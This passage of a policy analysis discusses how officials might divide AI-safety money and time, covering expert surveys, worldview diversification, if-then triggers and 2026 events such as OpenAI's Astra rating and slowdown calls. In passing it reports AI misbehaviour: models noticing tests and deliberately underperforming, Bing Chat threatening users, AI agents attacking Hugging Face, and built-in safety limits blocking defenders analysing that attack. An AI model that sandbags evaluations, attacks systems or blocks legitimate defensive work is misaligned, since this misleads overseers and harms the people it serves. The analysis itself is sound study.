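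Officials can also choose actions that leave room to respond. The easiest are reversible steps. For example, a company can offer a model through its own servers before deciding whether to let people download it. Some steps are reversible in principle but hard to reverse in practice. At the July workshop, the strongest opposition in the global discussions was to pausing AI agents already in use to review their effects. Participants thought it made more sense to deal with the risks before deployment than to try to withdraw the systems afterward.

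*Spare capacity* means money, people and equipment that have no fixed task yet. For AI, the people matter most, because training a specialist takes much longer than releasing funds. CFG says all its recommendations need technical expertise inside government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The first two would also help in many other emergencies.

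Mengesha expects companies to invest too little in *general resilience*, because whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the costs, while the benefits spread across society. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies state how they would respond to a set of scenarios. Officials could then find gaps between the plans. For example, a hospital network might rely on a cloud provider that plans to shut down in the same emergency. The registry would still start from listed scenarios, but people who have practised working together on one emergency should cope better with another.

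An official who uses the loss table to judge a reserve of this kind will always reject it. If the reserve costs 2 units and helps only in futures the table doesn't list, it adds 2 to every loss in the table, so waiting with a reserve looks worse than waiting without one in all three columns. Adding a reserve to broad measures or strict limits has the same effect, and refining the probabilities won't change this. The official has to decide the size of the reserve first, by judgement, and use the table only for the rest of the money.

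## Dividing money and attention among the risks

After setting aside a reserve for surprises, an official still has to divide the rest of the money. A ranking of risks by size is a poor guide, because it doesn't show how much good the next million would do on each one. The Delphi panel, for instance, ranked 24 risks but did not rate how much a given sum could reduce each of them.

### What the next ten million buys

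Suppose risk A is four times as important as risk B because it carries 40 units of expected harm and B carries 10. Governments and foundations already spend USD 200 million a year on A and USD 10 million on B. For either risk, each doubling of total spending prevents 5% of the harm, which is 2 units for A and 0.5 for B. An extra USD 10 million doubles spending on B but raises spending on A by only a twentieth.

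| Illustrative units of harm prevented | If spent on A | If spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| First USD 10 million | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Second USD 10 million | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Third USD 10 million | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Fourth USD 10 million | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Fifth USD 10 million | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The official should put the first USD 40 million into B, the less important risk, and only then start on A. The USD 40 million brings total spending on B to USD 50 million, against USD 200 million on A, which matches the four-to-one ratio of their importance. In general, when returns shrink like this, total spending by all funders on each risk should be proportional to its importance times its tractability. A funder should top up the risks that fall short of their share. Neglectedness matters only as a measure of how far short each risk falls.

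Tractability can reverse the result. If each doubling of spending prevented only 1% of the harm from B, the first USD 10 million spent on B would prevent 0.1 units, and A would come first even though it already has far more money.

The formula fails for risks that receive almost no funding. It implies that the first dollar spent on an untouched problem does unlimited good, but a small grant may achieve nothing if the work needs a laboratory or a team of ten. A risk may also be neglected because capable people tried to reduce it and gave up. Before funding a neglected area, an official should ask who has stopped working on it and why.

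### What technical researchers would fund next

Few surveys have asked experts about tractability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked about 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 researchers invited, many of whom had written key publications in these areas, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

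- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than USD 10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability:* an additional USD 10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

The team multiplied the two averages to get a score with a maximum of 25. Multiplying by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice, because the second statement concerns *additional* money, and a respondent who thinks an area already has plenty should give it a lower rating.

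| Research area | People who rated importance | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 3 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
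| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |

Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn ranked near the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues note that the practical areas have concrete objectives and a clear path to use. Respondents also agreed with one another most about these areas. Some said that evaluation could borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

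The wording of the tractability statement also probably favored tests. A new test is the kind of "measurable" advance that USD 10 million can produce in two years, and a theory rarely is. But a test reduces harm only if someone acts on a bad result, so an official who pays for tests of hacking ability should first find out who could delay the release of a model that scores too high.

The exact order is not very reliable. If one of the three people who gave the top area 5 for importance had given it 3, it would have dropped to sixth. The results for hidden abilities and for monitoring agents are more reliable, because 16 people rated the first and nine rated the second, and they largely agreed. The scores are good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but they are ratings of agreement, so an area that scores 20 does not deserve twice as much money as one that scores 10.

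### Eight areas that need more than ten million dollars

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out eight areas that respondents thought highly important but not tractable with USD 10 million over two years.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
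| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out of their developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights (the parameters that make a model work) and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, tamper-proof computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
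| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

A score of 3 means neutral, and only two areas averaged less than that, so "not tractable" is too strong a description of these figures. Understanding how language models reason is even among the survey's 15 most promising areas, because its importance score was so high.

Most of the eight are security engineering, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with more than USD 10 million launch coordinated programmes on them over two to five years. That is a sensible reading, but the survey did not ask what USD 100 million would achieve, so a government considering spending that much should ask security engineers first. It should also ask how much the companies would do anyway, since developers have a commercial reason to prevent theft of their models.

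### What the survey left out

The survey's results leave out all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, including research on ways to limit the concentration of power, because too few people rated them. The team had invited specialists in roughly equal numbers across the categories, but 84% of the respondents who described their expertise worked in machine learning or computer science. The survey therefore gives no evidence that money spent on fairness would do less good than money spent on testing for deception. An official who funded only the areas with scores would exclude fairness without having decided against it.

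The team also excluded policy and governance from the start, though another group of specialists considers it a priority. The February 2026 poll also asked AI safety leaders to choose up to three of 14 kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Policy and governance was among the top choices, along with advocacy and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

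The same leaders considered which risks others already cover. Of them, 73% wanted their community to do more work on people using AI to seize power. The leaders as a group wanted slightly less work on AI systems seizing power, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more. One respondent gave AI-enabled bioterrorism a lower priority because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. The respondent still feared bioterrorism, and the lower priority reflected how neglected the risk was rather than how dangerous.

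### Splitting a budget between camps

So far the official has needed one agreed figure for the importance of each risk. When two camps of experts disagree about that figure, the official can divide the money between their priorities. The best-known defence of this approach is by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. His foundation put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, including some that favoured animal welfare and others that favoured preventing global catastrophes.

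His argument holds only if the funder is very uncertain which worldview is best and the returns to putting everything behind one worldview shrink fast. For causes such as the risks of advanced AI, he guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

Suppose a funder has USD 100 million to spend across ten worldviews. The first USD 10 million would do 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any one worldview would double the good done. Spending everything on the best would do 10 units of good, while spending USD 10 million on each would do 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, spreading the money does more good unless the best worldview is at least nine times as good as each of the others.

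Karnofsky gives no formula for the shares, but a simple one follows if doubling the money spent on a risk always halves the value of the next dollar. In the illustrative table, each camp's weights are its estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do on each risk if all three had equal funding. The official trusts the first camp 60% and the second 40%.

| Illustrative weights | Misuse | Job losses | Concentration of power |
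|---|---|---|---|
| First camp (60% trust) | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Second camp (40% trust) | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Combined | 46 | 24 | 30 |

The combined weight for misuse is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46, and the other two columns work the same way. Under these returns, the best division of the money matches the combined weights, with 46% going to misuse, 24% to job losses and 30% to concentration of power. The value of the next dollar on each risk is its weight divided by its funding, so under this division it is equal for all three risks and moving money would gain nothing. With a 70/20/10 split, the next dollar would be worth 30 ÷ 10 = 3 on concentration of power and 46 ÷ 70 = 0.66 on misuse.

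The split depends only weakly on how much the official trusts each camp. Moving ten points of trust from the first camp to the second lowers the share for misuse by six points and raises the share for concentration of power by five. The split depends more on how fast returns shrink.

| If ten times the money achieves | Misuse | Job losses | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much (Karnofsky's guess) | 52% | 20% | 28% |
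| Five times as much | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Ten times as much (no shrinking) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The calculation also assumes that each camp's weights add up to 100, which gives the camps an equal say before the official decides how much to trust each one. If the second camp believes the stakes are ten times as large for every risk, its weights become 100, 300 and 600, and the combined split becomes 18/29/53. A camp that counts all future generations might multiply its weights by a million, and then even a little trust in it would determine almost the whole budget.

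Karnofsky acknowledges that there may be no meaningful way to compare the good done under different moral views, so he also offers an argument from fairness. People who did not yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever became rich should fund the others' causes too. By his figures, the rich person could give away 90% of the money and still achieve half of what they would have achieved alone. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) kept both ideas, combining confidence in each worldview, the value at stake and possible "fairness agreements". The fairness argument seems stronger for governments than for foundations, because government money comes from taxpayers in both camps.

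### The case for concentrating

Karnofsky himself sets out the opposing argument. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about USD 100. Karnofsky's foundation estimated that campaigns for better treatment of hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counted as much as a human's. If hens' suffering doesn't matter, those campaigns did no good at all. The two options would be about equally good only if the truth fell within a narrow range, so a funder who splits the money almost certainly spends much of it badly. Even a 1% chance that one option is 10,000 times better would justify funding it instead of the other.

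The same could be true of AI. An adviser who thinks a programme against loss of control has a good chance of saving billions of lives will find few rival programmes within a factor of nine of its value. But that adviser's estimates are usually the least certain in the comparison. Karnofsky replies that intelligent people know the arguments for each worldview and still reject it, so he considers the plausible ones roughly comparable in likelihood.

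In Karnofsky's view, a foundation faces no special penalty if it ends up doing no good, so it can accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of enormous success. A fraud regulator is in a different position, because fraud victims have a claim on its protection even if its money would do more good elsewhere.

The strongest practical reason to concentrate on a few risks is that a small office lacks the staff to cover many of them well. In Karnofsky's experience, a cause benefited hugely from having one full-time employee, along with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. An office that spreads four specialists over eight risks has half a person for each. Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversifying for someone who gives USD 100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. A small office can leave diversification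 to other funders, provided it checks that they cover the risks it drops.

One advantage of running several programmes instead of one is that staff who already know a subject can expand the work quickly if new evidence raises its priority. An agency that closed its work on job losses in 2026 couldn't rebuild the expertise in a few weeks.

### Measures that serve several camps

The official can avoid part of the conflict by paying for measures that several camps want. At the split described above, the next dollar spent on a specialised programme is worth the same for each of the three risks. If a testing centre is half as effective per dollar against each risk as the programme specialising in that risk, a dollar spent on the centre is worth 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 times as much. The centre is the better use of the next dollar whenever its relative effectiveness against the three risks, expressed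 as fractions like these, adds up to more than one.

The best evidence about which measures have wide support comes from two meetings in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese research institutes. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by cooperating, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. These areas include evaluations, standards for managing risk, and ways to verify commitments.

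A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It sorts its recommendations into seven policy areas and lists the directions that recur in all of them: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, safe organisational practices, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their promises. The table compares its proposals in three of the areas.

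| Measure | Against loss of control | Against cyberattacks | For users' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests that work even when a model recognises them | Harder tests of hacking ability | Quick, broad screening for unknown risks |
| Monitoring in use | Keeping a model's reasoning steps honest and readable | Spotting groups of agents that attack together | Identifying users who may be vulnerable |
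| Reporting and response | Making outside authorities aware of risky systems used inside companies | Shared reports of serious incidents | Clear routes for raising concerns and reporting incidents |

The same institution could do much of this work, but the tests differ, as Andrew Gamino-Cheong of the AI governance company Trustible points out in an article by the technology publisher TechTarget. A model might resist every attack and still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire. A testing centre therefore helps people who worry about discrimination only if it has instructions to test for it and the staff to do so.

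Some risks need wider use of existing methods more than they need new research. On child safety and sexual imagery, the 2026 document calls the science "comparatively mature" and says the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Another research grant there would probably do less good than enforcement. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, published the same document with an executive summary saying that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.

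Institutional capacity is harder to buy than a test. The AI safety leaders broadly agreed that talent, not money, limits their field, but five respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey wrote that the main obstacle to research on dangerous abilities was a lack of funding for top talent. These views differ less than they seem to, since an agency with money but low pay scales will be short of talent. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training programmes and subsidised access to the most advanced models. An official could add a permanent technical team, which would be useful whichever camp is right.

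The Singapore documents show agreement among the people who attended. None of the 2026 edition's seven areas covers discrimination, job losses or the concentration of power, partly because both editions exclude policy research. The 2025 edition does recommend measuring AI's effects on work, misinformation and privacy. Neither edition includes costs, so they work better as a list of candidates for funding than as a budget.

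### Where the camps want opposite things

Splitting a budget makes no sense when one camp thinks the other's programme does harm. If an official spends half the money on restricting open models and half on helping small companies release them, the two programmes partly cancel out. The weighted calculation can account for this by counting harm as negative value. Suppose the official puts 60% trust in a camp that values a programme at 10, and 40% in a camp that values it at −20. The programme's combined value is 6 − 8 = −2, so the official should drop or redesign it.

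People who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power can both support testing open models before release, since the results are useful to everyone. But when a model fails, those who fear misuse want the developer to hold it back, while those who fear concentrated power worry that whoever sets the pass mark will decide who may compete.

Monitoring has a similar problem. The 2026 Singapore document recommends infrastructure that identifies AI agents, so that investigators can trace their actions and catch coordinated attacks. A government could use the same infrastructure to see what its critics do with their agents. Respondents in O'Brien and colleagues' survey wanted more money for monitoring AI agents, but they wanted the monitoring kept outside direct government control because it overlaps with surveillance. Here the official can keep most of the benefit by funding the work through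 an independent body.

People disagree even about the area that scored highest in that survey. One respondent feared that research on forecasting new abilities would help developers build them, which could offset the gain in safety.

### Where money and attention go now

To direct more money to neglected risks, an official needs to know what others spend on each risk, and reliable figures are hard to find. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) and the French AI safety centre CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, and their white paper describes a "fog in which today's investments are made". Most available figures cover a single funder or give only a total. Open Philanthropy, for example, had paid out USD 25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks by 2025, and planned to spend USD 40 million on 21 areas of technical safety research. Neither figure shows what society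 spends on fraud or discrimination. Similarly, the count of 700 AI bills in US states in 2024 doesn't separate them by risk.

Many critics think the division is lopsided. TechTarget's article argues that cybersecurity, misuse and national security often get immediate attention from policymakers, while fairness, transparency, effects on workers and concentration of power are left for later. Its main example is a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed.

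The article's explanation is that security threats fit the agencies and laws that governments already have. An official can name the flaw and the team that has to fix it. Bias and job losses build up through the decisions of many organisations, so there is rarely a single point of failure or anyone clearly responsible. This explanation is plausible, and it would also account for some of the difference in tractability, since it is harder to spend money well on a problem that nobody is clearly responsible for. But one example can't establish a pattern, which would require counting the laws and budgets.

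Security could get attention sooner than fairness and still get too little attention or money. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, national security professionals lacked confidence that current or proposed limits on AI systems were in proportion to the danger.

An official can estimate how existing money is divided in one country or field by asking the main funders, then adjust the split to account for it. For example, an official with USD 100 million might keep 10 million in reserve and put 40 million into shared measures, leaving 50 million to divide among misuse, job losses and concentration of power. If other funders already spend 30 million on misuse and nothing on the other two, the 46/24/30 split should apply to the combined 80 million.

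| Illustrative figures, USD million | Misuse | Job losses | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division of the combined 80 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Already spent by others | 30.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The official's own 50 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 24.0 |

Without this correction, the official would have spent 23 million on misuse, 12 million on job losses and 15 million on concentration of power. The correction assumes that the others spend their money well. If half of their 30 million went to measures that don't work, only 15 million should count, and the official's spending on misuse would rise from 6.8 million to 14.9 million.

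## Acting now or waiting for evidence

After dividing a budget, an official still has to decide which measures to start this year and which to delay until researchers know more. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the damage may happen first. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more starkly that after a sudden leap in AI's abilities it might be too late to reduce the harm at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that warning and builds on the same scientific assessment.

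The choice is especially hard for AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Some rules are already dated. Several base extra checks on the computing power used to train a model, but developers now also improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, and these rules can miss those improvements.

Some evidence also appears only after people start using a system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a regulator who waited for those tests to show a problem would have missed it.

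### Rules that produce evidence

People who warn against premature rules have had some success. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of the US Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants no new rules until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before making major policy commitments.

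Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote all of these people in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good safety record can mislead them. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

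Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more research to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and show how similar this sounds to recent arguments about AI. The resemblance is only weak evidence against those arguments. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because the case against smoking was already strong by 1965, but the same demand can be reasonable when the evidence is thin.

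Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a type of release. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since passed a law requiring developers to report serious incidents and disclose their safety plans.

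The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry, testing and incident reporting, but they don't say what part regulators should play in them. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the law should force companies to provide information. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on that question, because a company has little reason to volunteer evidence that would lead to restrictions on its products. But they understate the drawbacks. Paying an outside team to assess every advanced model costs much more than filling in a registration form, and badly chosen questions could falsely reassure officials.

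### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a harm of 200 units. The official can pay for it now or wait a year while researchers study the danger. Suppose also that the research has a 70% chance of showing that the precaution is unnecessary.

- Acting now costs 10.
- Waiting costs 0.30 × 10 = 3 on average, because the official buys the precaution only if the research doesn't rule it out, plus 200 times the chance that the harm strikes during the year.

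Waiting saves 7 on average, and 7 ÷ 200 = 3.5%. The official should wait if the chance of harm during the year is below 3.5%, and act if it is above. This threshold is like the break-even probability of a precaution, but it counts only harm during the wait. If the harm can happen only in the 30% of cases where the research would not have ruled out the precaution, an overall chance of 3.5% means about 12% in those cases. The official can therefore ask an adviser, "If this danger is real, is there more than a 12% chance that it causes harm within a year?"

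Each row of the table changes one thing in the original case.

| Change (illustrative) | Wait if the chance of harm during the year is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| The research has only a 10% chance of ruling out the precaution | 0.5% |
| The harm is 2,000, not 200 | 0.35% |
| The precaution costs 20 if the government has to rush it next year | 2% |
| The precaution prevents only half the harm | 7% |
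| An unnecessary precaution does 20 units of damage before anyone withdraws it | 10.5% |

People who want early action tend to have the second, third and fourth rows in mind, while people who fear premature rules are thinking of the last two. An official can therefore ask both sides how likely a year of research is to settle the matter and how hard the measure would be to withdraw. If the official waits without funding any research, the only benefit is that the money is spent later.

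The calculation assumes the research is correct. If one in 20 all-clears were wrong and the harm followed, the expected loss would be 0.70 × 0.05 × 200 = 7, which cancels the whole saving. Such errors are a real danger with AI because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments.

An official can also drift into waiting year after year. If the chance of harm is 3% a year, waiting looks right each time, but the chance of harm over five years is 14%. Waiting another year is justified only if the official might learn something in that year, and the prospect of that usually shrinks after the first studies fail to settle the question.

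The 3.5% applies only to a harm 20 times as large as the cost of the precaution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Both figures are below 3.5%, but the harm from such a catastrophe would be vastly more than 20 times the cost of most precautions. The decision therefore depends mainly on how much of that harm the precaution would prevent.

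### How to write a trigger

An official who sets a trigger can prepare now and take on most of the burden only if a warning comes. Holden Karnofsky described the general form as an *if-then commitment*, which requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), he argued that people can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether the danger is imminent. An adviser who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both sign it, because the first expects that nobody will have to act on it.

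The default when evidence is missing matters as much as the threshold for acting. The 2025 edition of the safety report describes two arrangements. In one, new evidence of danger triggers safeguards, so a release goes ahead if there is no such evidence. In the other, developers must provide evidence of safety before release, so the model is held back until they do. The second arrangement suits irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

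A good trigger specifies the event, the action, someone independent to measure the event, and a review date. The table shows a vague promise rewritten as a usable rule.

| Part | Vague promise | Usable rule (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI threatens the water supply | A model takes control of a copy of a water company's network in at least 3 of 10 attempts, without human help |
| Measurement | The developer assesses the risk | A government institute runs the test and a second laboratory repeats it |
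| Action | Ministers consider further steps | Within 14 days, the developer limits access to vetted security staff |
| Review | Ministers keep the matter under review | The rule ends on 1 December 2027 unless parliament renews it |

Even this rule can miss a dangerous model. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds half the time would trigger it in 95% of tests, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would trigger it in only 7%. An attacker who could try 20 times with that second model would still have an 88% chance of getting in. Lowering the threshold to one success in ten attempts would catch this model 65% of the time, but it would also raise more false alarms, so the official has to weigh the harm of a needless restriction against the harm of a missed danger.

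A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having "High" hacking ability in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that the next one had reached "Critical", its top level. A government needs only days to order a company to restrict access, but it can't train inspectors in six months. It should hire the inspectors now and restrict access only if a trigger is met. Measures that several camps of experts want, such as testing and incident reporting, also have to start early, because without them nobody would notice that a trigger had been met.

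Existing triggers cover few of the risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's triggers, tracks only dangers that are measurable and either strike at once or cannot be undone. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual job losses and discrimination don't fit that definition, so officials who care about them would need to write separate triggers. For example, a law could extend unemployment benefits automatically if employment of young people in exposed occupations fell 25% behind that of their peers for two quarters in a row.

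### How triggers worked in 2026

Most AI triggers so far are voluntary promises by companies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to that year's main report, counts at least 12 companies with published or announced safety frameworks. It describes many of their thresholds as implicit, meaning that they show in what a company does but aren't based on measurable evidence of harm. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model parameters from theft. Schuett, a researcher who proposes internal auditors for AI companies, points out that pausing is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

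Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone takes the whole loss, while its competitors carry on and the danger remains. This describes the incentive fairly, but it was equally true when Anthropic made the promise. Officials should therefore expect companies to abandon voluntary commitments to pause when keeping them would mean losing ground to competitors, unless those competitors face the same rule.

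OpenAI's triggers had more effect. Its framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

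| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After its agents attacked Hugging Face, paused the use of its most advanced models in research where they could run code or reach the internet |
| After the attack | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
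| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The trigger led OpenAI to announce its suspicion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after forming it. The company also acted before it was certain, which is the cautious default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, under the new controls, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and that a significant number of tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

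But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations that decided the matter and judged its own safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). That conclusion is open to doubt, because by OpenAI's own figures Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its limits on hacking help. The halt rule is also easy to satisfy, because a company can end the halt by setting a standard itself. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but its framework gives none of them a veto.

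The threshold also did not cover the summer's best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as Critical, took no part in it. Less capable models carried out the attack, so the halt rule did not apply. The two-week pause was largely a response to an event that nobody had named in advance. Officials who write triggers should therefore include incidents and near misses as well as test scores.

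Governments can also act without waiting for a company. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive came after the models' release, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The same order would achieve little against an open-weight model. Because it only restricted foreign nationals' access, it would also do nothing about an American criminal or a model that misbehaved on its own.

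The institute had just asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The June directive did not count because the models had already been released. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new enforcement powers, due to take effect in August 2026, and to Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model. Those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release.

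These forecasts give an official no reason to rely on a release ban as the main safeguard, since the panel thought the chance of one by 2030 was about even. But the chance of a major harm event by 2031 was much lower, about 16% based on the panel's answers, so many panellists evidently expect governments to act on warnings before a disaster forces them to. The panel answered before July's attack, and the institute has said its next survey will be about AI's benefits.

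### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives signed it, calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced work if risks outpace human oversight. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* gives a later count of more than 1,250. The article describes the letter as a plea to slow AI development, but the passage it quotes asks for "the option to buy time" and says the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the field.

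That request is easier to defend than an immediate slowdown. Building the tools, such as ways to check that every company has stopped, costs far less than stopping and would address the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its pledge. The tools also take years to build, so this work belongs among the measures to start before any trigger is met. The letter is weaker evidence of what experts in general think, because nobody knows how many employees declined to sign.

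In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone seven months earlier, but the two positions are consistent if he thinks a slowdown works only when everyone joins it. Critics doubted the motive. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* raises the possibility of a "strategic retreat", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic" and that some experts question a slowdown too. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would keep the present leaders in front, so countries and companies that are behind have good reason to be suspicious. This doesn't show that the danger is invented, but officials can ask of any proposal whether it would let those who are behind catch up in the meantime.

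The Hugging Face attack also gave the opposing side an argument. Information Age reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, built-in safety limits designed to stop attackers got in the way. Hugging Face then got help from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai that anyone can download. An official who plans to restrict access in an emergency should therefore arrange exemptions for defenders first, so that they don't have to apply for them during an attack.

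Ordinary people are more willing to pause than governments have been. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian news article, reports a Public First poll for Politico, conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026 with more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Between 45% and 51% thought AI was developed enough and work on more powerful systems should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted that work to continue. In the United States, 44% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause and 40% did not. Yet almost half of his voters also said the country should not fall behind others in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. A pause would satisfy both wishes only if it bound rivals as well as American companies.

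### Did the summer's incidents change experts' minds?
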